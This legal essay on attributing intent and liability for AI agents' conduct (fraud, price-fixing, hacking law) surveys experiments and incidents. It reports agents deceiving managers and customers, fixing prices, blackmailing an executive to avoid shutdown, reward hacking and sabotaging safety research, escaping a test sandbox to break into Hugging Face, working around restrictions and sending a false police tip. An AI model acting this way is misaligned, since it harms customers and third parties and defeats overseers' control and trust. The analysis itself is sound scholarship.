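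A prosecutor would then have statistics on what the program did but no evidence that its owner had wanted it. The case against her would be stronger if she saw that other traders filled fewer than one in a thousand of the program's large orders, understood why and kept it running. She would then resemble the operator in *Quoine* who discovers a mistake before the contract is made and leaves the program on. Proving that she now intended the cancellations would still be harder than it was with Coscia.

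### Rules that do not require a plan

Price-fixing law has a different gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law similarly requires an agreement or a concerted practice, a looser form of coordination. A company that watches its rival's prices and independently decides to match them generally breaks neither rule.

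The two petrol station owners could each have bought a program and told it to maximise profit without speaking to each other. The instrument rule attributes the high prices to the owners, but it does not create an agreement between them. If they had agreed to use programs that would keep prices high, that agreement would be enough, whichever program chose the prices.

Some market-abuse rules depend on an order's effects rather than the trader's intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulator need not prove that the trader meant to mislead, though she can defend herself by showing that she had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A learned version of Coscia's strategy could therefore break this rule. But the companion directive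 on criminal penalties requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation only when it is intentional.

Other rules require firms to control their trading programs. EU law requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have systems and risk controls that prevent disorderly trading and stop anyone from using the algorithms for market abuse. A regulator can then examine what the firm tested, what limits it set and whether anyone could stop the program, even if no one knows why the program placed a particular order. The firm is responsible for its own failure of control, so the regulator doesn't need to attribute a mental state to the program or trace one back to its programmer.

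Competition law has fewer rules of this kind, and designing them is difficult. A rule that limited what pricing programs can learn about the market, in order to prevent collusion, could lead companies that followed it to charge higher prices. In simulations with Q-learning programs, *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) found that withholding information sometimes raised the programs' profits, in conditions where standard theory predicts the opposite. Requiring companies to test a pricing program against copies of itself and against rivals' programs before using it would be a better start, because the test would measure prices directly.

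## Evidence that AI agents choose means nobody asked for

Pricing programs that learn by trial and error leave little record besides their prices. An AI agent built on a language model receives its task in ordinary words and usually writes out some reasoning as it works, so researchers can compare what a person asked for with what the agent did.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an early comparison of this kind in 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm. Simulated colleagues warned it that the firm was in trouble and needed better results, and one passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. Management disapproved of trading on such tips, but GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of runs and then usually gave its manager a different reason for it.

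The firm had asked for profitable trades, so the illegal trade and the cover story were both means nobody had asked for. But the researchers had created the pressure and supplied the tip. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites the experiment among studies that show what agents can do, typically in stylised games that lack the feedback and enforcement of real markets. Later experiments gave newer models whole businesses to run.

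### Agents with a profit target

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in realistic business operations. They had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each run a simulated vending machine business for a year (Harvard, *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 2026). Each agent started with $500 and some snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, without telling them either to break rules or not to.

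Harvard describes a "broad pattern" of misconduct but gives no rate for each model. To refuse refunds, agents called defects normal product variation or invented company policies. When four agents shared a market and could email one another, some of them fixed prices. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up after one member discovered that another was undercutting it.

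The researchers also charged the agents for the text they generated, which made long reasoning expensive. Some agents began dismissing most refund requests, often without reading them properly. Nobody had asked for this either, but it followed from a cost the researchers had set.

In the earlier example, the user who asked for $1 million and got invented complaints about a rival gave her agent much the same instruction as the agents in this experiment received. The experiment is therefore good evidence about users who state a goal and no limits, but weaker evidence about users who forbid deception, because nobody told these agents not to deceive.

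Their proposals to fix prices could be explicit. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reproduces an email from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to a rival running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, proposing prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. In its reasoning, the agent had listed "contacting George about pricing" alongside a routine stock order. In another Andon Labs test, the same model proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Unlike the petrol station programs in the earlier example, these agents put their proposals in writing, but no human owner had made or approved any of them.

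A model's behaviour varies from one version to the next. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors but performed worse in the simulation. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the deceptive conduct of earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, but cautions that this does not prove the model would behave the same way in a live business. Even so, a shopkeeper who tested her agent in May could not have assumed that an upgrade would behave as well.

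The other party can affect an agent's behavior as much as the agent's own model does. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran competing coffee roasters for 30 simulated days, each with a revenue target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra always ran one roaster, while the researchers varied the model running the other. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, each firm sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue, but the swap left neither better off.

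GPT-6 Astra also proposed such a trade to a roaster run by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which declined because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Claude Sonnet 5.5 never accepted, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs. There were only three runs per pairing, so the rates are rough. But a firm that deployed GPT-6 Astra under these conditions could have ended up with false or accurate accounts, depending on which model the other company used.

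Agents can also become more deceptive with experience. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents bid for contracts and then revise their own instructions. The agents increasingly misrepresented what they could do because this won more contracts, although no prompt had told them to deceive. The bidding took place entirely in text, and language models judged the results.

In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026), agents were assigned to maximise a company's profit. In a majority of runs, they suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime that had already happened, to protect the company. The study used a single scenario, so it does not give a general rate, but it shows that a profit goal can lead agents to conceal crimes as well as to take unfair advantage of customers.

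A user who names only a goal may still intend wrongdoing. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People were much more likely to cheat when they could delegate the task to an AI agent than when they acted themselves, especially if they could set a high-level goal without explicitly telling the agent to cheat. Some people may therefore give a vague instruction because they hope the agent will do what they would rather not request. An instruction such as "make as much money as you can" doesn't show whether the user wants fraud or has never considered it.

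### Threats and conflicting instructions

In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic put models into invented companies with access to internal email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him by threatening to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. According to The Jerusalem Post, such conduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals, and models from several companies often disobeyed explicit instructions.

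These rates do not describe ordinary office use, because the researchers showed the model the executive's secret and left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown. A model may also recognise such a scene as a test. Anthropic declined to publish full results from these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it suspected an evaluation. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation, in which the company doubts that the tests represent what the model would do in a real emergency. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave without that suspicion.

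Anthropic now traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But in later case studies, Anthropic described agents failing in other ways, by altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human acting on the agent's behalf.

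Some of these experiments concern the agent's goals as well as its means. An agent that fixes snack prices is still pursuing the profit its user asked for, but one that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced may be pursuing a goal that no user set, which is further from what the instrument rule was designed for.

### Passing the test without doing the task

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) defines reward hacking as achieving a specified reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. If a programmer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to make the tests pass even though the code doesn't work.

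In a November 2025 paper, Anthropic researchers gave an experimental model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks of the kind used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. In one test it tried to sabotage research code about 12% of the time. The researchers had made cheating easy to learn, so this percentage is weak evidence about commercial models. More generally, they found that training a model to exploit one loophole can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

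AI agents can choose means nobody asked for even without an explicit reward. In one condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents adapted by using less text and giving less accurate answers. This resembled reward hacking, but the agents had received no feedback and no explanation of how payment worked.

### When people ask for an attack

The most serious incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a set of security exercises. The models were supposed to work in an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the exercises.

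OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent high-risk hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, and OpenAI's security team separately discovered the unusual activity. OpenAI then tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow its research, and said the incident showed the need for better alignment and monitoring.

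People had asked the models to hack, but only against practice targets. The models attacked other targets and stole the solutions, which nobody had asked them to do. This was also reward hacking on a large scale, since stealing a solution earns a good score without solving the exercise.

The four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had a different cause. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a security test. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. When a model attacks a real company after a tester has told it that everything is simulated, it has largely followed its instructions.

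Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even as it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Anthropic called the conduct misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercises, sometimes tried to stop and never concealed evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found nothing else as serious.

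Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping these incidents together. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out, that Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and that Britain's AI Security Institute did so on purpose. In his view, the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. This criticism is fair, and it matters for liability because a careless tester may be at fault however the model behaves. But it does not explain why the models attacked someone else's systems once they could reach them.

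### Ordinary requests

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked his AI agent to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let users cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. He had asked to get ahead of other people, but most people would take his request to mean asking the gym or watching for a cancellation.

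Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar conduct by Claude models. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past a browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

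In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project when it obtained an access token, which works like a temporary password, from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In another, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server. Neither assigned task involved wrongdoing, and each model was trying to complete its task.

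Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The best-known case, from 18 July, was different. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a task that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip as someone who might have seen a person "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

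Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. Sending the tip did not require working around any restriction, so the case is closer to the towel contract in the earlier example, where the agent did something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid.

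The police found the tip among the website's spam, and no investigator had received it. Anthropic did not discover what had happened until 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic reported that all the cases had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that blocked all the described actions in its tests. It acknowledged that alignment training is not yet enough on its own. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. Such verification is important because most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the company that built the model.

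Reports from ordinary users are more varied and harder to check. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected about 700 cases. Claw Times describes one agent that was told not to change some computer code and created a second agent to change it. Another deleted and archived hundreds of emails without showing its user the plan she had required. Common Dreams reports that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits. The collection can show that agents do these things outside laboratories, but not how often, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

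NDTV's *'Agents of Chaos'* describes another study, in which researchers gave agents email, chat and the ability to run code in a closed laboratory. The agents leaked sensitive data, erased files and obeyed people who had no authority over them. The researchers had deliberately put them in difficult situations, so the study is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do.

Developers' monitoring comes closer to giving a rate for ordinary work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. That is fewer than 100 circumventions and fewer than two clear cases of dishonesty per million outputs. A long task can require hundreds of outputs, so a company with many agents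 could see workarounds fairly often even though almost every step is harmless.

### What a deployer could expect

By the end of 2026, a business that deploys an AI agent has good reason to expect some kinds of misconduct. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, including by using someone else's access. An agent with a profit target and no other limits may mislead customers or propose price-fixing. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators, warned businesses about agents' misbehaviour in a March 2026 paper. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the paper's evidence came from simulations, but that the models were already in commercial use. The gym booking and the state agency's database have since provided examples from real websites.

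This evidence matters to the legal test of foreseeability, which mainly concerns the kind of harm, but it is much less useful for predicting a particular act. The same request can lead to honest work in one run and a sham sale in the next, depending on the model's version, the cost of its reasoning or the agent on the other side. A deployer who knows that an agent gets around a restriction in fewer than one output in 10,000 still does not know which restriction it will get around or who will be harmed.

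Even a careful list of prohibitions may not help her predict it. The instructions for the webpage task covered purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not a false lead in a murder case.

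## Whose intent it is when the agent chooses the means

Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits an offence if she pretends to give the police information about a crime, knowing that she has none. Anyone who had typed the Philadelphia homicide tip herself would have committed that offence. Here, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the tip. The instrument rule can treat Anthropic as having sent it, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip at the time, so the guilty knowledge the offence requires was missing.

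The same problem can arise in ordinary business. Suppose a shopkeeper tells the AI agent on her sales platform to sell 200 unsold heaters by the end of the month. When customers ask about fire safety, the agent tells them that the heaters passed a safety test, although nobody tested them. To convict anyone of fraud, a prosecutor must usually prove that a person meant to gain by the false statement and either knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. According to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, the question is whether the relevant person had the required knowledge, not whether the AI system did.

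### Intending the lie, or being certain of it

The shopkeeper intends the lie if she tells the agent to mention a test that never happened, or if she reads a draft, knows it is false and lets the agent send it. In either case she uses the message to carry out her plan, as Coscia used his decoy orders to carry out his.

The user in the example chose only the goal, and intending a goal does not mean intending every means to it. A passenger who tells a taxi driver that she must reach the station by six does not intend for him to run a red light. If the passenger had added "whatever it takes", a jury might treat the words as permission to break the law, but people also say this when they only want someone to try hard. The innocent-agent cases don't settle the user's intent either, because they begin with someone who already has a crime in mind.

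English law also lets a jury find intention where a defendant did not want a result but knew it was virtually certain. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge had told the jury that it could infer intent if the father realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this standard was too low and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

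American civil law has a similar rule. The Restatement (Second) of Torts treats an actor who knows that a result is substantially certain as if he had wanted it (quoted in Ayres and Balkin, 2024, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*).

The shopkeeper is far from certain that her agent will lie, but a large deployer may be closer to certainty. If agents circumvent restrictions at a rate near the upper bound that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, a company whose agents produce ten million outputs a year could be practically certain that its agents will sometimes get around a rule.

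The commentary on the current Restatement of torts suggests that this kind of certainty is not intent. It would confine the rule to defendants who know that harm will reach a particular person, or someone in a small group in a limited area. Otherwise a firm that builds skyscrapers would count as intending the injuries that some of its workers will almost certainly suffer over the years. This limit is sensible, and it protects most deployers. It would not protect the sales platform if its staff discovered that the agent was giving the same false answer to every customer who asked, and left it running.

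### Running the risk

Recklessness is easier to prove, because a defendant can consciously run a risk without knowing which harm will follow. The Law Commission tests this with section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012. That section makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, either to get someone to enter into an investment agreement or while reckless about whether the statement may have that effect.

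In the Law Commission's example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products persuade more people, and it sends them without anyone checking. Even if the company "made" the statements, it did not know they were false. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware the system might send false statements and that taking this risk was unreasonable. The Law Commission thinks this may be difficult, because the company was not aware of any particular statement, and the way it developed and tested the system may have made the risk look remote.

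This was a fair assessment in 2025, but evidence since then has strengthened the prosecutor's case. Experiments have shown agents with profit targets deceiving customers, and a sales director who had read about those experiments could hardly deny knowing of the risk. A director who had never heard of them might not be reckless, even if it was foolish to leave the messages unchecked. A company's own tests can therefore become evidence against it, but they can also help its defence, because a company that tested carefully and added safeguards can better argue that the remaining risk was reasonable.

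Proof of recklessness is not enough to convict someone of an offence that requires intent. American wire fraud, for example, requires an intent to defraud, and the main federal hacking offences require intentional access.

### Choosing not to know

Courts sometimes treat a person who avoids learning a fact as if she knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that this doctrine, called wilful blindness, requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, using a model bought abroad that carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The case concerned patents, but the Court drew the doctrine from criminal law and distinguished it from recklessness.

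This rule would cover the shopkeeper if two customers asked her about the imaginary safety test and she responded by switching off her copies of the agent's messages. Merely leaving the messages unread would not be enough, because people use agents partly to avoid having to read everything, and a long unread log is normal.

The doctrine would also miss most people who set a vague goal and hope the agent will cheat for them, because hoping that it will cheat is neither believing that it probably will, to a high degree, nor taking a deliberate step. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) adds that the developer may have made the choice for the user. In the paper's main example, a system creates further agents without telling the user, so her ignorance results from the system's design.

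Wilful blindness also replaces only knowledge. If the offence requires a purpose to deceive, the prosecutor must still prove that.

### The worm that made too many copies

Another approach is to tie the intent to something the defendant did earlier. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a program that had done far more damage than its author wanted.

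Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to expose weak security on computer networks. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether each machine already had a copy. Because other programmers might set their machines to falsely report a copy, he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. A machine checked 70 times would therefore end up with about ten extra copies.

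Morris had underestimated how often the worm would check a computer for an existing copy. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby prevents their authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that he had to intend the loss as well as the access. The court found the statute's punctuation inconclusive, so it compared the 1984 and 1986 versions. The 1984 version specified a mental state for both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version specified one only for the access. The court therefore held that Morris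 had to intend only the access, and it upheld his conviction.

As Kerr notes, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Sablan* (1996). Congress has since divided the offence into three, according to the text on the US government's govinfo site. The first covers knowingly transmitting code and intentionally causing damage. The second covers intentional access that recklessly causes damage. The third covers intentional access that causes damage and loss, with no stated mental state for either result.

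This fits a case where a user tells an agent to break into a rival's server and the agent also wipes it. The user intended the access, so under the last offence it does not matter that she never wanted the damage. This reasoning does not fit a user with a lawful goal. A researcher asked Claude Mythos 5 for help with a statistics project, and the model used an access token to query a state agency's database, which no human had intended it to access.

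The legislative history that counted against Morris would help this researcher. The court quoted a 1986 Senate report, from when Congress changed the mental state required for one form of access from "knowingly" to "intentionally". According to the report, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A person who carelessly gives an agent too much freedom resembles the defendants Congress meant to exclude.

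OpenAI's test in July 2026 is a harder case because people had asked the models to hack. But on the facts OpenAI disclosed, nobody there intended the models to enter Hugging Face's systems, whereas Morris designed his worm to enter machines where he had no account. *Morris* therefore helps establish a user's intent only when the user wanted some wrong done and the agent did too much of it.

### Knowledge in three places

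In the heater example, suppose the developer's tests showed that the model sometimes invents facts when it has a sales target. The platform, which deploys the agent, knows that it set such a target and that nobody reviews the messages. The shopkeeper knows that nobody ever tested the heaters. Anyone who knew all of this would have known that a lie was likely. But the developer has never heard of the heaters, the platform doesn't know whether anyone tested them, and the shopkeeper doesn't know what the developer found.

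Longer supply chains make this worse. The Law Commission describes a medical diagnosis system in which one company trains the basic model, another adapts it, a specialist helps prepare the data and a healthcare provider uses the result. The provider can stop using the system at once but may have had little control over its design. The data specialist may have influenced the design considerably but has no contact with patients.

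American courts can sometimes combine what different people within one company know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which Mukherjee and Chang cite, a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The court allowed the jury to combine the employees' knowledge, reasoning that a corporation divides knowledge among its staff. Otherwise a company could escape liability by making sure no single employee knew enough.

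The doctrine has limits even inside a company. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining innocent pieces of information from different employees. The heater example is harder still, because the knowledge belongs to three separate businesses that never agreed to deceive anyone. The programmer-knowledge test from *Quoine* does not help either, because it depends on identifying the person who chose the price, and the heater example has no equivalent person who chose the lie.

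### Replacing intent in civil cases

Courts usually infer a person's intent from her actions. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argued that this inference fails when a machine-learning system acts for reasons that even its makers cannot explain, because its conduct is little evidence of any person's purpose. He proposed a sliding scale in which courts would keep the ordinary tests of intent when people supervise a system or can see how it reaches its decisions, and relax them as the system becomes more autonomous or less transparent.

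The sliding scale would reward supervision, but some supervision is only nominal. If the shopkeeper clicks "approve" on hundreds of messages a day without reading them, she might regain the protection of the intent test. A court could respond by asking whether she had the time and information to judge what she approved. It would then be assessing how carefully she supervised the agent, which is much the same as asking whether she was negligent.

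Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards openly. They reason that AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do, so a rule that depends on intention could shield the people who use them from liability. They propose that a court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably. Where the law expects more than reasonable care from a human, such as a financial adviser who must put clients first, it would expect the same when software does the job.

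The heater buyers would then no longer have to prove that anyone knew of the lie. They could argue that the platform should have taken precautions. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which Mukherjee and Chang also apply, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L). Suppose having a person check safety claims would cost the platform $2,000 a year and, without the check, there is a 5% chance each year of false claims that cost buyers $100,000. P × L is $5,000, which is more than $2,000, so the platform should have paid for the check.

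Ayres and Balkin argue that the law usually requires proof of what a defendant actually thought in order to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online had some awareness that others might take his words as threats. Otherwise, people might avoid saying things they were entitled to say, for fear of misjudging what counts as a threat. Software has no liberty to protect and is not deterred from speaking.

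One objection to a negligence standard is that the people who pay damages are human and can be deterred from publishing. A small newspaper that used an agent to write about politicians could be liable for carelessness, while a rival that wrote its own stories would be liable only if it knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this by keeping the ordinary rules of defamation, with some qualifications, for a human who decides to publish a program's output. Their answer doesn't cover an editor whose agent publishes stories nobody has read. Applying a negligence standard to her is defensible because the knowledge-or-recklessness test protects people's freedom to say what they have decided to say, and she had not decided to publish those stories.

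### Borrowing from employment and agency law

A court could instead, as Lior proposes, hold the user liable for harm the AI agent causes, just as an employer is liable for an employee. Mukherjee and Chang object that software cannot owe the duties a legal agent owes. Employer liability also depends on a wrong by the employee, and an AI agent treated as an instrument commits no wrong of its own.

One reply is to ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. *Law-Following AI* (2025) suggests a similar comparison when it describes agents as increasingly capable of actions that would be "illegal if performed by humans". Asking this question works well for negligence, because a court can compare the agent's conduct with a careful person's.

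For fraud, the court would also have to imagine what the employee knew. A sales assistant who invented the safety test would be committing fraud, and the shop would have to pay, but one who honestly repeated the claim from a supplier's leaflet would not be. The court would have to decide which assistant the agent resembled, so it would again have to consider the agent's own mental state.

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as an agent having information that its user lacks. He warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Vicarious liability avoids part of this difficulty by giving the incentive to a human. But a shopkeeper who cannot monitor her agent effectively can respond only by using it less, restricting it or buying insurance.

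Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead treat it as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Part of their solution is to limit what an agent can do through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange requests. They would also add the duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest to the values that developers train into models. This answers the objection that software cannot owe duties, because engineers can build in the behaviour a duty requires even if the software owes no duty. However, an API can reject a payment above a fixed limit far more easily than it can reject a false sentence about a heater. Prevention also does not determine who pays for the wrongs that still occur.

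### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that both sides of the debate misunderstand intent. In their view, the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and never simply to describe someone's state of mind. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer.

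Gervais and Nay would weigh several factors to decide when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and then attribute that conduct to a human or a company. The law firm Jones Walker explains that this separates attribution from legal status, so the system does not have to become a legal person. Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. One examined whether agents keep pursuing an objective through repeated failures, and the other whether they devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Computer scientists have formal definitions of intention that might refine such tests.

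In the heater case, a court taking this approach might consider whether the agent mentioned the safety test only to hesitant customers and dropped the claim once they had paid. That pattern would suggest that the lie served the sale rather than being a random mistake. The buyers could then argue that the shop should be held liable for intentional deception.

Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI systems can have intentions, but the practical difference is smaller than it looks, since Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to programs. A case that Gervais and Nay cite in their own support raises a more serious objection. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took old bomb casings from an air force range and said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had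 presumed criminal intent instead of letting the jury decide whether he had it. Gervais and Nay point out that juries often infer intent from circumstances, but those juries are inferring the defendant's intent.

They reply that intent serves different purposes in different areas of law, so what is enough for a contract may not be enough for a conviction. This is persuasive for contracts, where the other party relies on what she can see. It is less persuasive for civil fraud, because a finding that the shopkeeper deceived her customers implies that she was dishonest, and a pattern in the agent's messages cannot prove that.

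### The agent's conduct as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang use an AI system's conduct as evidence of what the humans behind it intended, foresaw or neglected. Their approach, which they call "operational agency", treats what the system pursues as evidence of intent, what it can predict as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. They then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved, and weigh each link as heavy, moderate or light.

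In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Suppose the developer's documents show that the developer rewarded the system for collecting data quickly and gave legal checks a lower priority. Suppose also that its testers had reported that the system kept choosing to copy protected material, the system's logs contained infringement warnings, and the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. Mukherjee and Chang would weigh the developer's link heavily and treat these facts as strong evidence of negligence or even recklessness. The user's link would be light if she had asked only for the report, but heavy if she had told the system to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

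This is a useful way to organise evidence that three companies hold, and it could help the heater buyers show who was careless, but it is weaker as proof of intent. Models can learn to exploit a reward in ways their developers never wanted, so a system's goals may not be the "encoded, operational will of its human creators" that Mukherjee and Chang describe. A reward for completed sales shows that the developer wanted sales, but not whether it wanted the system to lie to get them.

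Their argument about foresight has a similar weakness. An unread warning in a log is evidence of negligence, because it shows what the developer could have known. They also suggest that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks described in its model's training text. Since that text may include much of the public internet, this would treat developers as knowing about almost every danger anyone has written about.

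Mukherjee and Chang can reply that they are offering evidence for a court to weigh, not an automatic conclusion. They would give more weight to repeated warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons than to a single email about a possible risk. This is convincing, but in their stronger case a human read the warnings and decided to carry on, so a court could find recklessness under the existing rules. The framework helps investigators find such a person, but it cannot supply a guilty mind if there is no such person.

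### Why crime is different

The heater buyers need their money back whether or not anyone meant to cheat them, so civil law can reasonably rely on an objective standard. A prison sentence for fraud is harder to justify if the defendant was only careless.

From 1981, English law applied an objective test for recklessness, under which a court could convict someone of reckless criminal damage even if she had given no thought to an obvious risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the flames to go out. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords overturned their convictions and abandoned the objective test. Lord Bingham reasoned that a person who genuinely does not see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. The same reasoning would protect a shopkeeper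 who never imagined that her agent might lie.

Ayres and Balkin include criminal law among the areas where the problem they describe arises, and they would apply a standard of reasonableness even where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human. That would be a mistake for serious crimes, because the person who would go to prison needs protection from an objective test, though Ayres and Balkin are right that an AI program does not.

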